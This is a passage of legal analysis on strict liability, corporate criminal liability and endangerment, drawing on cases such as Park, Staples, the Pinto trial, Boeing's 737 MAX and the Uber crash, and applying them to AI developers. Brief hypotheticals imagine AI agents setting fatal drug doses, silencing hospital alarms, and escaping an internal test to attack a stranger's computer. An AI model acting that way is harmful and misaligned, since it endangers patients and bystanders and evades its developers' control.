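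The majority contrasted this with a Los Angeles ordinance that had required people with felony convictions to register if they stayed in the city for more than five days. The Court had earlier refused to let the city convict a woman who did not know of this duty. Holding a grenade gives a person reason to ask about registration, while being in Los Angeles does not.

Later that year the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an industrial company in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971). Prosecutors accused the company of shipping sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acids without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, which travel in the driver's cab so that anyone dealing with a crash or a fire can see what is in the truck. The maximum penalty was a $1,000 fine or a year in prison. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the regulations.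 The Court held that the shipper had to know only the facts, not that the regulations existed, because regulation of dangerous products is so probable that the law presumes anyone who handles them is aware of it.

A mistake about the cargo itself would still have been a defence. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *United States of America v. International Minerals & Chemical Corporation* (1971), one justice imagined a company that also dealt in olive oil and whose employees accidentally put acid in the olive oil tanks. The government's lawyer agreed that such a company could plead that it did not know what it was shipping. He added that the transport regulator had asked Congress in 1960 to remove this defence and make shippers absolutely liable, and that Congress had refused.

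### The responsible corporate officer

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime jelly. The agency wrote to Park again. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors came back in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found rodents and some contaminated food.

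Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He told the jury that he could not have done anything "more constructively" than what his staff were already doing. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. The maximum for a first offence was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975 and stated what lawyers now call the responsible corporate officer rule, or the *Park* rule. A prosecutor must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He need not have taken part in the violation or known of it. An officer must look for violations and correct them, and above all must set up measures that will prevent them. Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted that this duty was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the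 public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

The rule has one built-in defence. An officer may claim that he was powerless to prevent the violation, because the statute does not require what is "objectively impossible". If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. Park's lawyers never asked for a jury instruction on this defence. It would probably not have helped him much, because the Court remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, it did not follow that he could not keep 16 warehouses clean. The Philadelphia letter also weakened his case, because it showed that he had reason to distrust his system of delegation before the Baltimore inspection. Some of the same people were in charge of sanitation at both sites.

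It is debatable whether this is liability without fault. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two others, said that the majority had described a negligence standard. He agreed with that standard but objected that the trial judge had not given it to the jury. In his view, the instruction to convict if Park had a "responsible relation to the situation" amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. In 1948 the Senate had voted for a higher standard, which would have limited criminal liability under the Act to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the amendment.

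Park paid a $250 fine, but Austin "Jack" DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison under the same rule. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that affected as many as 56,000 people, according to the National Law Review's *Father and Son Food Company Executives Sentenced to Prison for Salmonella Outbreak*. Both men pleaded guilty, as responsible corporate officers, to the misdemeanour of sending adulterated eggs to other states. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the federal appeal court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms by two votes to one. It held that the offence did not require the DeCosters to have known of the violation and that three months was not grossly disproportionate.

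The trial judge had found no record that either man knew the eggs on sale were infected, but did not consider them merely unaware executives. Food Safety News' *8th Circuit approves jail sentences for egg men in 2-1 ruling* (2016) reports that they had positive salmonella tests before July 2010 but did not then test their eggs, and that they knew employees had deceived and bribed government inspectors. The dissenting judge relied on the guilty pleas, in which neither man conceded knowing of the contamination. The full court refused to rehear the case that September, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* (2016), and the Supreme Court declined to take it in 2017.

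The prosecution therefore did not have to prove any mental state to convict the DeCosters, but the judge relied heavily on their state of mind to justify prison. Similarly, in *Twigg*, the parents' dismissal of warnings did not matter to guilt but counted at sentencing. An executive who had known nothing would have a better argument against a prison term, but the decision does not settle whether that argument would succeed. Section 2.05 of the Model Penal Code would rule out prison, because it treats a conviction that rests on strict liability as only a "violation", which carries no prison term.

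### Scrap metal and a rifle

The Supreme Court has also refused to extend this line of cases. In *Morissette* (1952) a man openly collected spent bomb casings from a government bombing range and sold them as scrap, and said he had thought they were abandoned. A federal court convicted him of taking government property after ruling that his belief was no defence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Theft-like crimes came from the common law, which had always required a guilty mind. The Court assumed that Congress meant to keep this requirement when it copied such a crime into a statute without mentioning intent. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the obvious effect of removing the requirement was "to ease the prosecution's path to conviction".

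*Staples* set a limit that matters more for technology, because it concerned the same section of the same Act as *Freed*. Police found an AR-15 rifle at Harold Staples's home. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per trigger pull, but somebody had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted parts from the military version, so that it could fire continuously. That made it a machine gun in law, and it was unregistered. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for a conviction if Staples knew the weapon was dangerous and of a kind that the law was likely to regulate. Staples received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

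The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not had to prove that Staples knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. Thomas accepted that guns are dangerous, but reasoned that some dangerous things, such as cars, are so common that owning one does not alert people to strict regulation. Roughly half of American homes contained a gun. He doubted, for example, that Congress would want to imprison a driver whose exhaust emissions had risen above the legal limit between inspections without his noticing. The existing gun regulations did not settle the matter, since food stamps are heavily regulated too and the Court had required proof of knowledge there. The possible ten-year sentence was a further reason to think that Congress had not meant to punish owners who did not know their guns had these features.

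Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that the jury had found that this particular weapon, which was easy to convert, should have put its owner on alert, and had not convicted Staples merely for owning a gun. Thomas answered that judges must decide which classes of objects put their owners on alert, and cannot leave that to each jury's opinion of how dangerous an item seems. He thought machine guns and artillery might well belong in the same class as grenades, but ordinary rifles did not.

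In *United States v. Gamblin* (1997), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, still treated grenades as "quasi-suspect" after *Staples*. It held that the government did not have to prove that the defendant knew his grenades had the destructive capability that brought them under the Act. His lawyer therefore could not question a witness about whether the defendant knew they were armed.

English judges start from a similar presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords quashed her conviction for being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose, because the statute did not clearly remove the requirement. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, set out the exceptions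 in *Gammon* (1984), a case about builders in Hong Kong who had departed from approved plans. The presumption is strongest where the offence is "truly criminal". It can give way only where the statute deals with a matter of social concern, such as public safety, and strict liability would make people more careful.

That last condition is sensible. In *Lim Chin Aik* (1963), the same court had refused to convict a man for being in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had published or shown to him. There had to be something the accused could do to help him obey the law, such as carrying out inspections or improving his business methods. Otherwise, punishing him would protect nobody.

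### Canada's middle category

English and American courts have usually had to choose between requiring a guilty mind and requiring no fault at all. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a third option in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company polluted a creek by dumping the rubbish beside it. Prosecutors charged the city under a provincial water law that allowed fines and, for repeat offenders, up to a year in prison.

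Justice Brian Dickson thought both existing choices were bad. If prosecutors had to prove intention or negligence, pollution would often go unpunished, because the evidence of how carefully a company had behaved was in the company's own hands. If care made no difference, a company that had already taken every reasonable precaution could be convicted anyway, and had no reason to take more. He therefore divided offences into three categories. For true crimes the prosecution must prove a mental state. For absolute liability offences it need prove only the act, and there is no defence of having been careful. Between them he placed what he called strict liability, under which the prosecution proves the act and the accused can escape conviction by proving that he took all reasonable care. (In the wider sense common elsewhere, both of the last two are strict liability offences.)

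This defence, called due diligence, succeeds if the accused reasonably believed in facts that, if true, would have made the act innocent, or took all reasonable steps to avoid the event. For a company or a city, the court asks whether it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work. Dickson put public welfare offences in the middle category unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise. The Court ordered a new trial so that the city could produce evidence of its precautions.

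In 1985 the same court held that Canada's constitution bars legislatures from making absolute liability offences punishable by prison, and in 1991 it allowed the burden of proving due diligence to stay with the accused. Britain has no general due diligence defence, but Parliament often writes one into particular statutes, such as the Food Safety Act 1990.

Under the *Park* rule, an American officer has to produce only some evidence for his defence, but it must be evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. A Canadian defendant has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, but may succeed even if it could have prevented the harm, provided that the precaution it left out was more than reasonable care required. A developer with thorough test records would surely prefer the Canadian rule, but one that kept no records would have little evidence to offer under it.

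### Crimes of creating danger

All the offences so far concern goods or premises that fall short of some standard. Another group covers dangerous conduct of any kind. These offences do require a mental state, usually recklessness, but they do not require that anyone be harmed.

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Recklessness has its usual meaning here. A driver who knowingly runs a red light at a blind junction can commit the offence even if the side street turns out to be empty.

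The Model Penal Code's offence of reckless endangerment avoids the difficulty in *Broughton*, where a manslaughter charge failed because there was a one-in-ten chance that the victim would have died anyway. Suppose a company lets an AI agent adjust the drug pumps in a hospital after staff have seen it set fatal doses in simulation. The prosecution would have to prove that the company knew of the danger, had no adequate reason for taking the risk, and exposed real patients to it. It would not have to prove that a particular safeguard would have saved a particular patient. Pennsylvania has adopted the section almost word for word, and its courts have read it as requiring actual danger, so pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough. An agent that sets the same doses only in a simulation endangers no one, as long as the simulation is sealed off from real systems.

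Section 220.2 deals with larger disasters. It is a felony to cause a catastrophe knowingly or recklessly by explosion, fire, flood, the collapse of a building, the release of poison gas or radioactive material, or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A person who recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of fire, explosives or other dangerous means" from that list commits a misdemeanour, even if the catastrophe never comes. A third paragraph covers people who knowingly or recklessly fail to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a catastrophe, if they have a legal duty to act or if they did or assented to the act that threatens it. (Some of the offences now being proposed for AI developers also punish a failure to prevent harm.)

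Pennsylvania enacted the section with heavier penalties, and risking a catastrophe there is a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison. In *Karetny* (2005), the state's supreme court let that charge proceed against two men responsible for a Philadelphia pier with a nightclub on it. The pier had fallen into the river in 2000, killing three women, and prosecutors alleged that the men had kept it open despite warnings that it was failing.

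The developer of an AI system would argue that it is not one of these "dangerous means", because everything on the list is a physical force or substance and judges normally read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same sort. The prosecution would reply that "any other means" is broad, and could add that an agent which opens a dam's gates causes a flood, which is on the list. The prosecution's argument seems stronger where the harm is physical. It is weaker where the agent destroys only data, however many people that affects. In either case the developer must have been aware of a risk of catastrophe, and a general worry that something might go wrong would probably not be enough.

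### Grenade or rifle

Suppose a legislature makes it a crime to release, without a licence, any AI system that can break into a hospital's network unaided, and the statute does not mention a mental state. A developer releases a system that it believes cannot do this. Some weeks later it turns out that it can. If the system is like a grenade, the developer had notice that strict rules were likely and released it at its peril. If it is like Staples's rifle, the prosecution must prove that the developer knew of the ability. (A state that follows the Model Penal Code's default rule might settle on recklessness instead.)

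The argument for treating such systems like grenades rests on who develops them. Training a large model takes expert staff and a great deal of money, so no one comes to have one by accident or inheritance. A company that runs evaluations for hacking ability does so because it suspects the ability may be there. Its position is much like that of a firm in the acid business, which should expect acid to be regulated. Taft's reasons in *Balint* also apply, since the developer can find out what its system can do far more easily than the hospital can, and outsiders would struggle to prove what its engineers knew. *Staples* is compatible with this view, because Thomas thought that machine guns could count as suspect even though guns in general do not. A court could likewise separate the most capable AI systems from the rest.

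On the other side, AI systems are ordinary, useful objects, and most of their uses, such as writing letters and checking code, are innocent. "AI system" also covers spam filters, so a judge would have to find a narrower class that puts people on notice of likely regulation, and under *Staples* the jury cannot supply one. AI systems most closely resemble the rifles in *Staples* in that they can have hidden features. Thomas worried about owners whose rifles had worn down into automatic weapons or been secretly modified, with nothing visible on the outside. A model can similarly have an ability that its developer's tests did not reveal, and a customer who retrains it may add one without meaning to. If the penalty is ten years in prison, an American court would be reluctant to assume that the legislature wanted to punish people who did not know about such an ability.

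The argument from notice is strong against a company that trains the most capable systems and tests them for dangerous abilities, but weak against a dentist whose booking software contains such a system. *Staples* makes it harder to treat the two alike, because judges following it should consider what people can legitimately expect of the particular thing they are dealing with. A legislature could avoid most of the dispute by specifying the required mental state and defining which systems the law covers.

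But even a developer with full notice cannot find out everything its system might do by inspecting it, whereas Balint could have found out what he was selling and Park could have sent someone to check the Baltimore warehouse for rodent droppings. The developer can find out whether it has a licence, has run the required tests and has reported the results, so an offence of failing to do those things would fit the old cases well. If the offence were instead that the system had behaved badly, the developer might have no way of being sure of complying with the law except to keep the system switched off.

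## Ford, Boeing and the L'Aquila earthquake experts

Developers test their AI systems before release, so a prosecutor would seldom have to show that they never considered the danger. The defendants in three earlier cases had also studied a risk before it killed people. Ford had crash-tested the Pinto, Boeing had analysed its new flight-control software, and a panel of Italian experts had met to discuss a series of earth tremors. Even so, no court convicted Ford or Boeing, and the only conviction that survived in Italy was of an official who had told the public there was no danger.

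### The Pinto trial

On 10 August 1978 Judy Ulrich, aged 18, was driving her younger sister and a cousin through northern Indiana in a 1973 Ford Pinto. They had just bought petrol, and WRTV's *1980* (2020) says she had slowed down to check the petrol cap. A van hit the Pinto from behind, the car burst into flames, and all three girls died. Ford had put the Pinto's fuel tank far back in the car, where a rear collision could damage it. Two months before the crash, the company had announced a recall of 1.5 million Pintos to fix this, according to Time's *A charge of company crime*. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, and a judge refused to dismiss the charge.

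Indiana's definition of recklessness, like the Model Penal Code's, requires a conscious disregard of possible harm. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, hoped to prove this from Ford's files. A California appeal court later described some of the company's tests in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a civil case about another Pinto fire. Fuel tanks in prototypes and a production car had leaked after impacts at about 21 mph. Cars that Ford tested with a rubber bladder inside the tank did not leak, so its engineers knew of both the weakness and a remedy.

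The Indiana jury saw little of this evidence. Judge Harold Staffeldt kept out most of the material on earlier model years because the girls had been in a 1973 car. In February 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*, he said in open court that he might already have admitted enough improper evidence to get a conviction overturned. He then refused to admit several documents that Cosentino considered crucial. An AI developer could likewise object to evidence from tests of an earlier model.

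*The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) reports that Staffeldt also confined the question of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow with the recall in the summer of 1978, during the 41 days before the crash. The jurors were therefore not judging Ford's decision, years earlier, to sell a car with the tank in that position.

Ford's defence team, led by the former Watergate prosecutor James Neal, argued that the Pinto was stationary when the van hit it. That would have made the impact much more violent than a bump between two moving vehicles, and O'Reilly's *1978*, a textbook account, credits this argument with persuading the jury. The argument is essentially about causation, because if the crash would have set any small car on fire, the position of the fuel tank made no difference. Ford also said that any criminal liability belonged to the van's driver.

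The jury acquitted Ford on all three counts. Some jurors said afterwards that they thought the company had been negligent, but not enough to convict it under the homicide statute. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000. According to a press report reprinted in Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*, local people estimated that it was spending at least $27,000 a month on flats for its staff during the trial, so it evidently cared about more than the fine.

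The jury never had to decide whether a company is reckless if it knows its product's test results and sells the product anyway, so the acquittal does not settle that question. The tests would probably have been the best evidence against Ford if Staffeldt had admitted them.

### How Boeing misled its regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push its nose up in a steep, high-speed turn. Airline pilots never fly this manoeuvre, but the aircraft had to perform it safely to be certified. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing later extended MCAS to much lower speeds, so it could switch on around take-off and landing.

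One group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots needed. Boeing told the first group, but not the second, about the extension of MCAS. It badly wanted the Evaluation Group to require only "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. A higher level would have required sessions in a flight simulator, making the MAX less attractive to airlines.

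In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that in November 2016 its chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, saw what he took to be MCAS "running rampant" at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. Boeing also admitted that neither man corrected the Evaluation Group's mistake and that Forkner twice asked the group to leave MCAS out of its report. The group left it out, and the airlines' manuals did not mention MCAS either.

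Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated during both flights. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Seattle Times report republished by AviationPros, attributes the crashes mainly to poor design, because a single faulty sensor could trigger the system. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. A prosecutor could have used that as evidence that the company was aware of a risk of death, but Boeing was charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States.

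### Why prosecutors chose fraud

The U.S. Department of Justice explained its choice in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren in November 2024. Federal manslaughter law applies only within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States", and neither crash had happened there. Fraud involving aircraft parts carries a heavier penalty if someone dies. But the judge in Forkner's case had held that MCAS was not a "part" under the statute, although Boeing had conceded in its 2021 agreement that it was. Conspiracy to deceive the Evaluation Group was the most serious charge the department thought it could prove.

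The fraud charge was also more practical because prosecutors did not have to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that anyone at Boeing had foreseen a death. They only had to prove a dishonest agreement to obstruct the regulator's work. The drawback was that the fine depended on how much money Boeing had saved, not on how many people had died. Boeing had saved $243.6 million in training costs, and the maximum fine was twice that.

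An AI developer whose system kills people abroad might be in much the same position as Boeing. American prosecutors might have no homicide offence to charge, but they could still prosecute the company if it had lied to an American regulator about the system's tests.

The question of whether the fraud had caused the deaths came up indirectly, when the victims' families claimed the rights that federal law gives to crime victims. To qualify, they had to show that Boeing's crime had directly and foreseeably harmed their relatives. The government opposed them, but Judge Reed O'Connor found for the families in the *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He reasoned that, with full information, the Evaluation Group would have required simulator training and put MCAS in its report. Foreign regulators would have done the same, and the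 pilots would have known how to override the system. The crew of an earlier flight on the same Lion Air aircraft had overridden it with the help of a third pilot who happened to be on board.

The government argued that Boeing's employees had known too little about how MCAS would behave to foresee a crash. O'Connor answered that they needed to foresee only "a general danger", not the exact sequence of events. But he was deciding who counted as a victim, so he needed only to find causation more likely than not. In a manslaughter trial, the prosecution would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that trained pilots would have saved the aircraft, and *Broughton* shows how easily such a case can fail.

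### The pilot and the company

Forkner was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged. His trial in March 2022 took less than four days, and the jury acquitted him of wire fraud in under two hours. The main issue was whether he had known that MCAS worked at low speeds. The defence said the simulator episode was a glitch, and a Boeing test pilot testified that he had looked into it and had it fixed. A senior engineer, David Loffing, testified that he had told Forkner by phone about MCAS's extension to low speeds. Nobody could produce a record of the call, and Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that did not mention the extension. Flying reported that one juror blamed a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

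The case against the company lasted much longer. Under the 2021 agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because it would have given Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor.

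Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), prosecutors gave up seeking a conviction. Boeing agreed to bring its total penalty up to the maximum of $487.2 million, pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and invest $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. It also agreed to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He called the risk of losing at trial, which prosecutors had cited, "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the offence. He still dismissed the charge, since precedent does not allow a judge to refuse merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public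 interest.

Some of the families challenged the dismissal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had consulted the families properly and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused a rehearing on 22 May 2026 and issued its mandate on 18 June (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). By 1 September the payments to the families were about to begin (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Each victim's estate is due an equal share of about $1.28 million. Boeing has not been convicted, although it has admitted in writing to a crime that a federal judge found had caused 346 deaths.

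### When no single employee knows enough

American federal courts usually attribute crimes to companies under a rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty of a crime if one of its employees commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank does not matter. Prosecutors accepted that Boeing's senior management had not facilitated the deception, but two technical pilots were enough. (An AI agent is not an employee for this purpose, though some proposals would treat it as one.)

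The rule still requires at least one guilty employee. Suppose Forkner and his colleague, the technical pilots who briefed the Evaluation Group, really did not know that MCAS had been extended. Boeing's engineers knew, but briefing the group was not their job. Nobody would then have lied, so the company would not have committed fraud, even though it had kept a vital fact from its regulator. A company that had not confessed could use this defence, though Boeing hardly could after its confession.

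Some courts have tried to solve this problem by adding together what different employees know, an approach called collective knowledge. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, a federal appeal court, approved this instruction because it was concerned that companies would otherwise divide up their work and escape liability on the ground that no one employee had understood the whole operation.

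Other judges have been more cautious, especially where the offence requires dishonesty. In a 2010 civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew. That seems right for fraud, since combining the knowledge of honest employees does not show that anyone lied. Recklessness is harder to classify because it requires both awareness of a risk and conscious disregard of it. Awareness is a kind of knowledge, so perhaps a court could combine it across employees, but it is unclear who consciously disregards a risk if nobody has seen the whole of it.

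The states have their own rules. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code makes it harder to convict a company than federal law does. Under section 2.07, the board or a "high managerial agent" must have authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A technical pilot would probably not count as such an agent.

Suppose an AI developer sells an agent to a hospital. A tester has seen the agent switch off alarms in a simulation, but does not know who will use it. A salesman knows that the hospital will connect it to patients' monitors, but has not seen the test. The manager who approves the sale knows neither fact. If a patient dies after the agent silences an alarm, none of the three was aware of the risk, so under *respondeat superior* the company was not reckless either. Under *Bank of New England*, however, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew both facts. The prosecution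 would have a much stronger case if the manager had arranged for test reports not to reach him, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

A charge of criminal negligence avoids some of this difficulty, because a reasonable manager would have asked for the test results. The responsible corporate officer rule avoids it too, but it applies only to certain regulatory offences.

### Senior managers and corporate manslaughter in Britain

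English law used to make large companies even harder to convict. Unless a statute provided otherwise, prosecutors had to prove that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" was personally guilty. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but in 1990 the manslaughter trial of P&O European Ferries collapsed. The judge would not add together the failings of several people, and there was too little evidence against anyone senior enough to represent the company.

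Parliament responded, after a long delay, with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below what can reasonably be expected" of the organisation in the circumstances. The way senior management ran those activities must also have been a substantial element in the breach. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

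The prosecution therefore does not have to show what any particular person knew. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety law and, if so, how serious the failure was and how great a risk of death it posed. It may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged the failure. In the hospital example, the strongest evidence against the developer would be that it had no system for getting test results to the people who approved sales, even though their ignorance of those results protects it from a charge of recklessness.

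The Act generally applies only when the fatal harm occurs in the United Kingdom, so it would not have covered the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia even if Boeing had been British. Small firms are also easier to convict than large ones because their managers are closer to the work. The first company convicted under the Act, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, a small firm, after one of its geologists died when a trial pit collapsed.

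For other offences, Parliament has recently replaced the old attribution rule. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). The section makes a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, and good compliance procedures are no defence. Since 2023, a similar rule had applied only to economic crimes. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages those activities.

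The head of safety testing at an AI company could well meet this definition, but someone in Forkner's position might not. A former FAA engineer quoted by the Seattle Times called him "a small tooth on a small cog". If the head of safety testing recklessly allowed an agent to damage other people's computers, the company could be guilty too. But section 250 does not allow prosecutors to combine the knowledge of several managers, so a single manager must have committed the whole offence.

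### False reassurance in L'Aquila

The Italian prosecutors charged individuals rather than an organisation, so attribution was not an issue. Small tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months when the government's expert commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. In October 2012 a trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, of manslaughter. He sentenced each man to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had asked for, according to Physics World.

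Many scientists took this as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody knows how to do. Billi had anticipated the objection. According to Science Chronicle (2016), he wrote that he blamed the defendants not for failing to predict the earthquake but for their "complete failure to properly analyse" the threat. He also criticised them for ignoring a 1995 paper that forecast a major earthquake in the area by 2015. In his view, they had let the authorities use them in a "media operation" to calm the public.

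Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left their houses after a strong tremor and spent the night outside. To establish causation, prosecutors said that De Bernardinis's reassurances had persuaded residents to sleep indoors instead, where collapsing buildings killed them, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted all six scientists. The commission had concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be excluded, which fairly described what was known. But in an interview recorded before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told the public that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Eos reports that most experts regard his reassurances as false, and that the appeal judges blamed him partly because of that interview.

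The judges cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They upheld his conviction over 13 deaths but acquitted him over 16 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The verdicts presumably differed on causation, since the prosecution had to show that each victim had stayed indoors because of what he said. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the scientists' acquittals (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

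The appeal courts' distinction seems sound. The scientists were uncertain and said so, and, as the Court of Appeal held in *Rudling*, acknowledging a possibility is not the same as being aware of a serious risk. De Bernardinis was no better at predicting earthquakes than they were, but he claimed a certainty he had no grounds for, and people relied on it. Unlike Boeing's technical pilots, he did not have to be dishonest to be guilty, because the Italian charge was negligence.

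A developer could be in either position. It might accurately tell a hospital that its agent did nothing harmful in 10,000 tests but might still fail in rare cases, and the hospital could decide to keep a nurse watching the monitors. If the developer instead said that the agent could not silence an alarm, and the hospital sent the nurse home, that statement would help connect the developer to a patient's death. Prosecutors might also find the statement easier to prove than the state of mind of the engineers who trained the system.

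However, candour is a limited defence, because a warning helps only people who receive it and can act on it. Residents of L'Aquila could have slept outside, and a hospital can keep a nurse on duty. But if an agent escapes from an internal test and attacks a stranger's computer, the stranger has had no warning.

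## Deaths caused by automated driving

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), this was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

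### What the software perceived

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radars, cameras, a laser scanner and its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road when Herzberg, pushing a bicycle, walked across where there was no pedestrian crossing.

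The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
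| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's way |

Two design features explain these errors. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also had no rule that a pedestrian away from a crossing might intend to cross. It could have inferred that intention from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

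Uber had good reason to foresee jaywalking. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and it had trained those drivers to expect them.

### The disabled brakes

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for any situation that required hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

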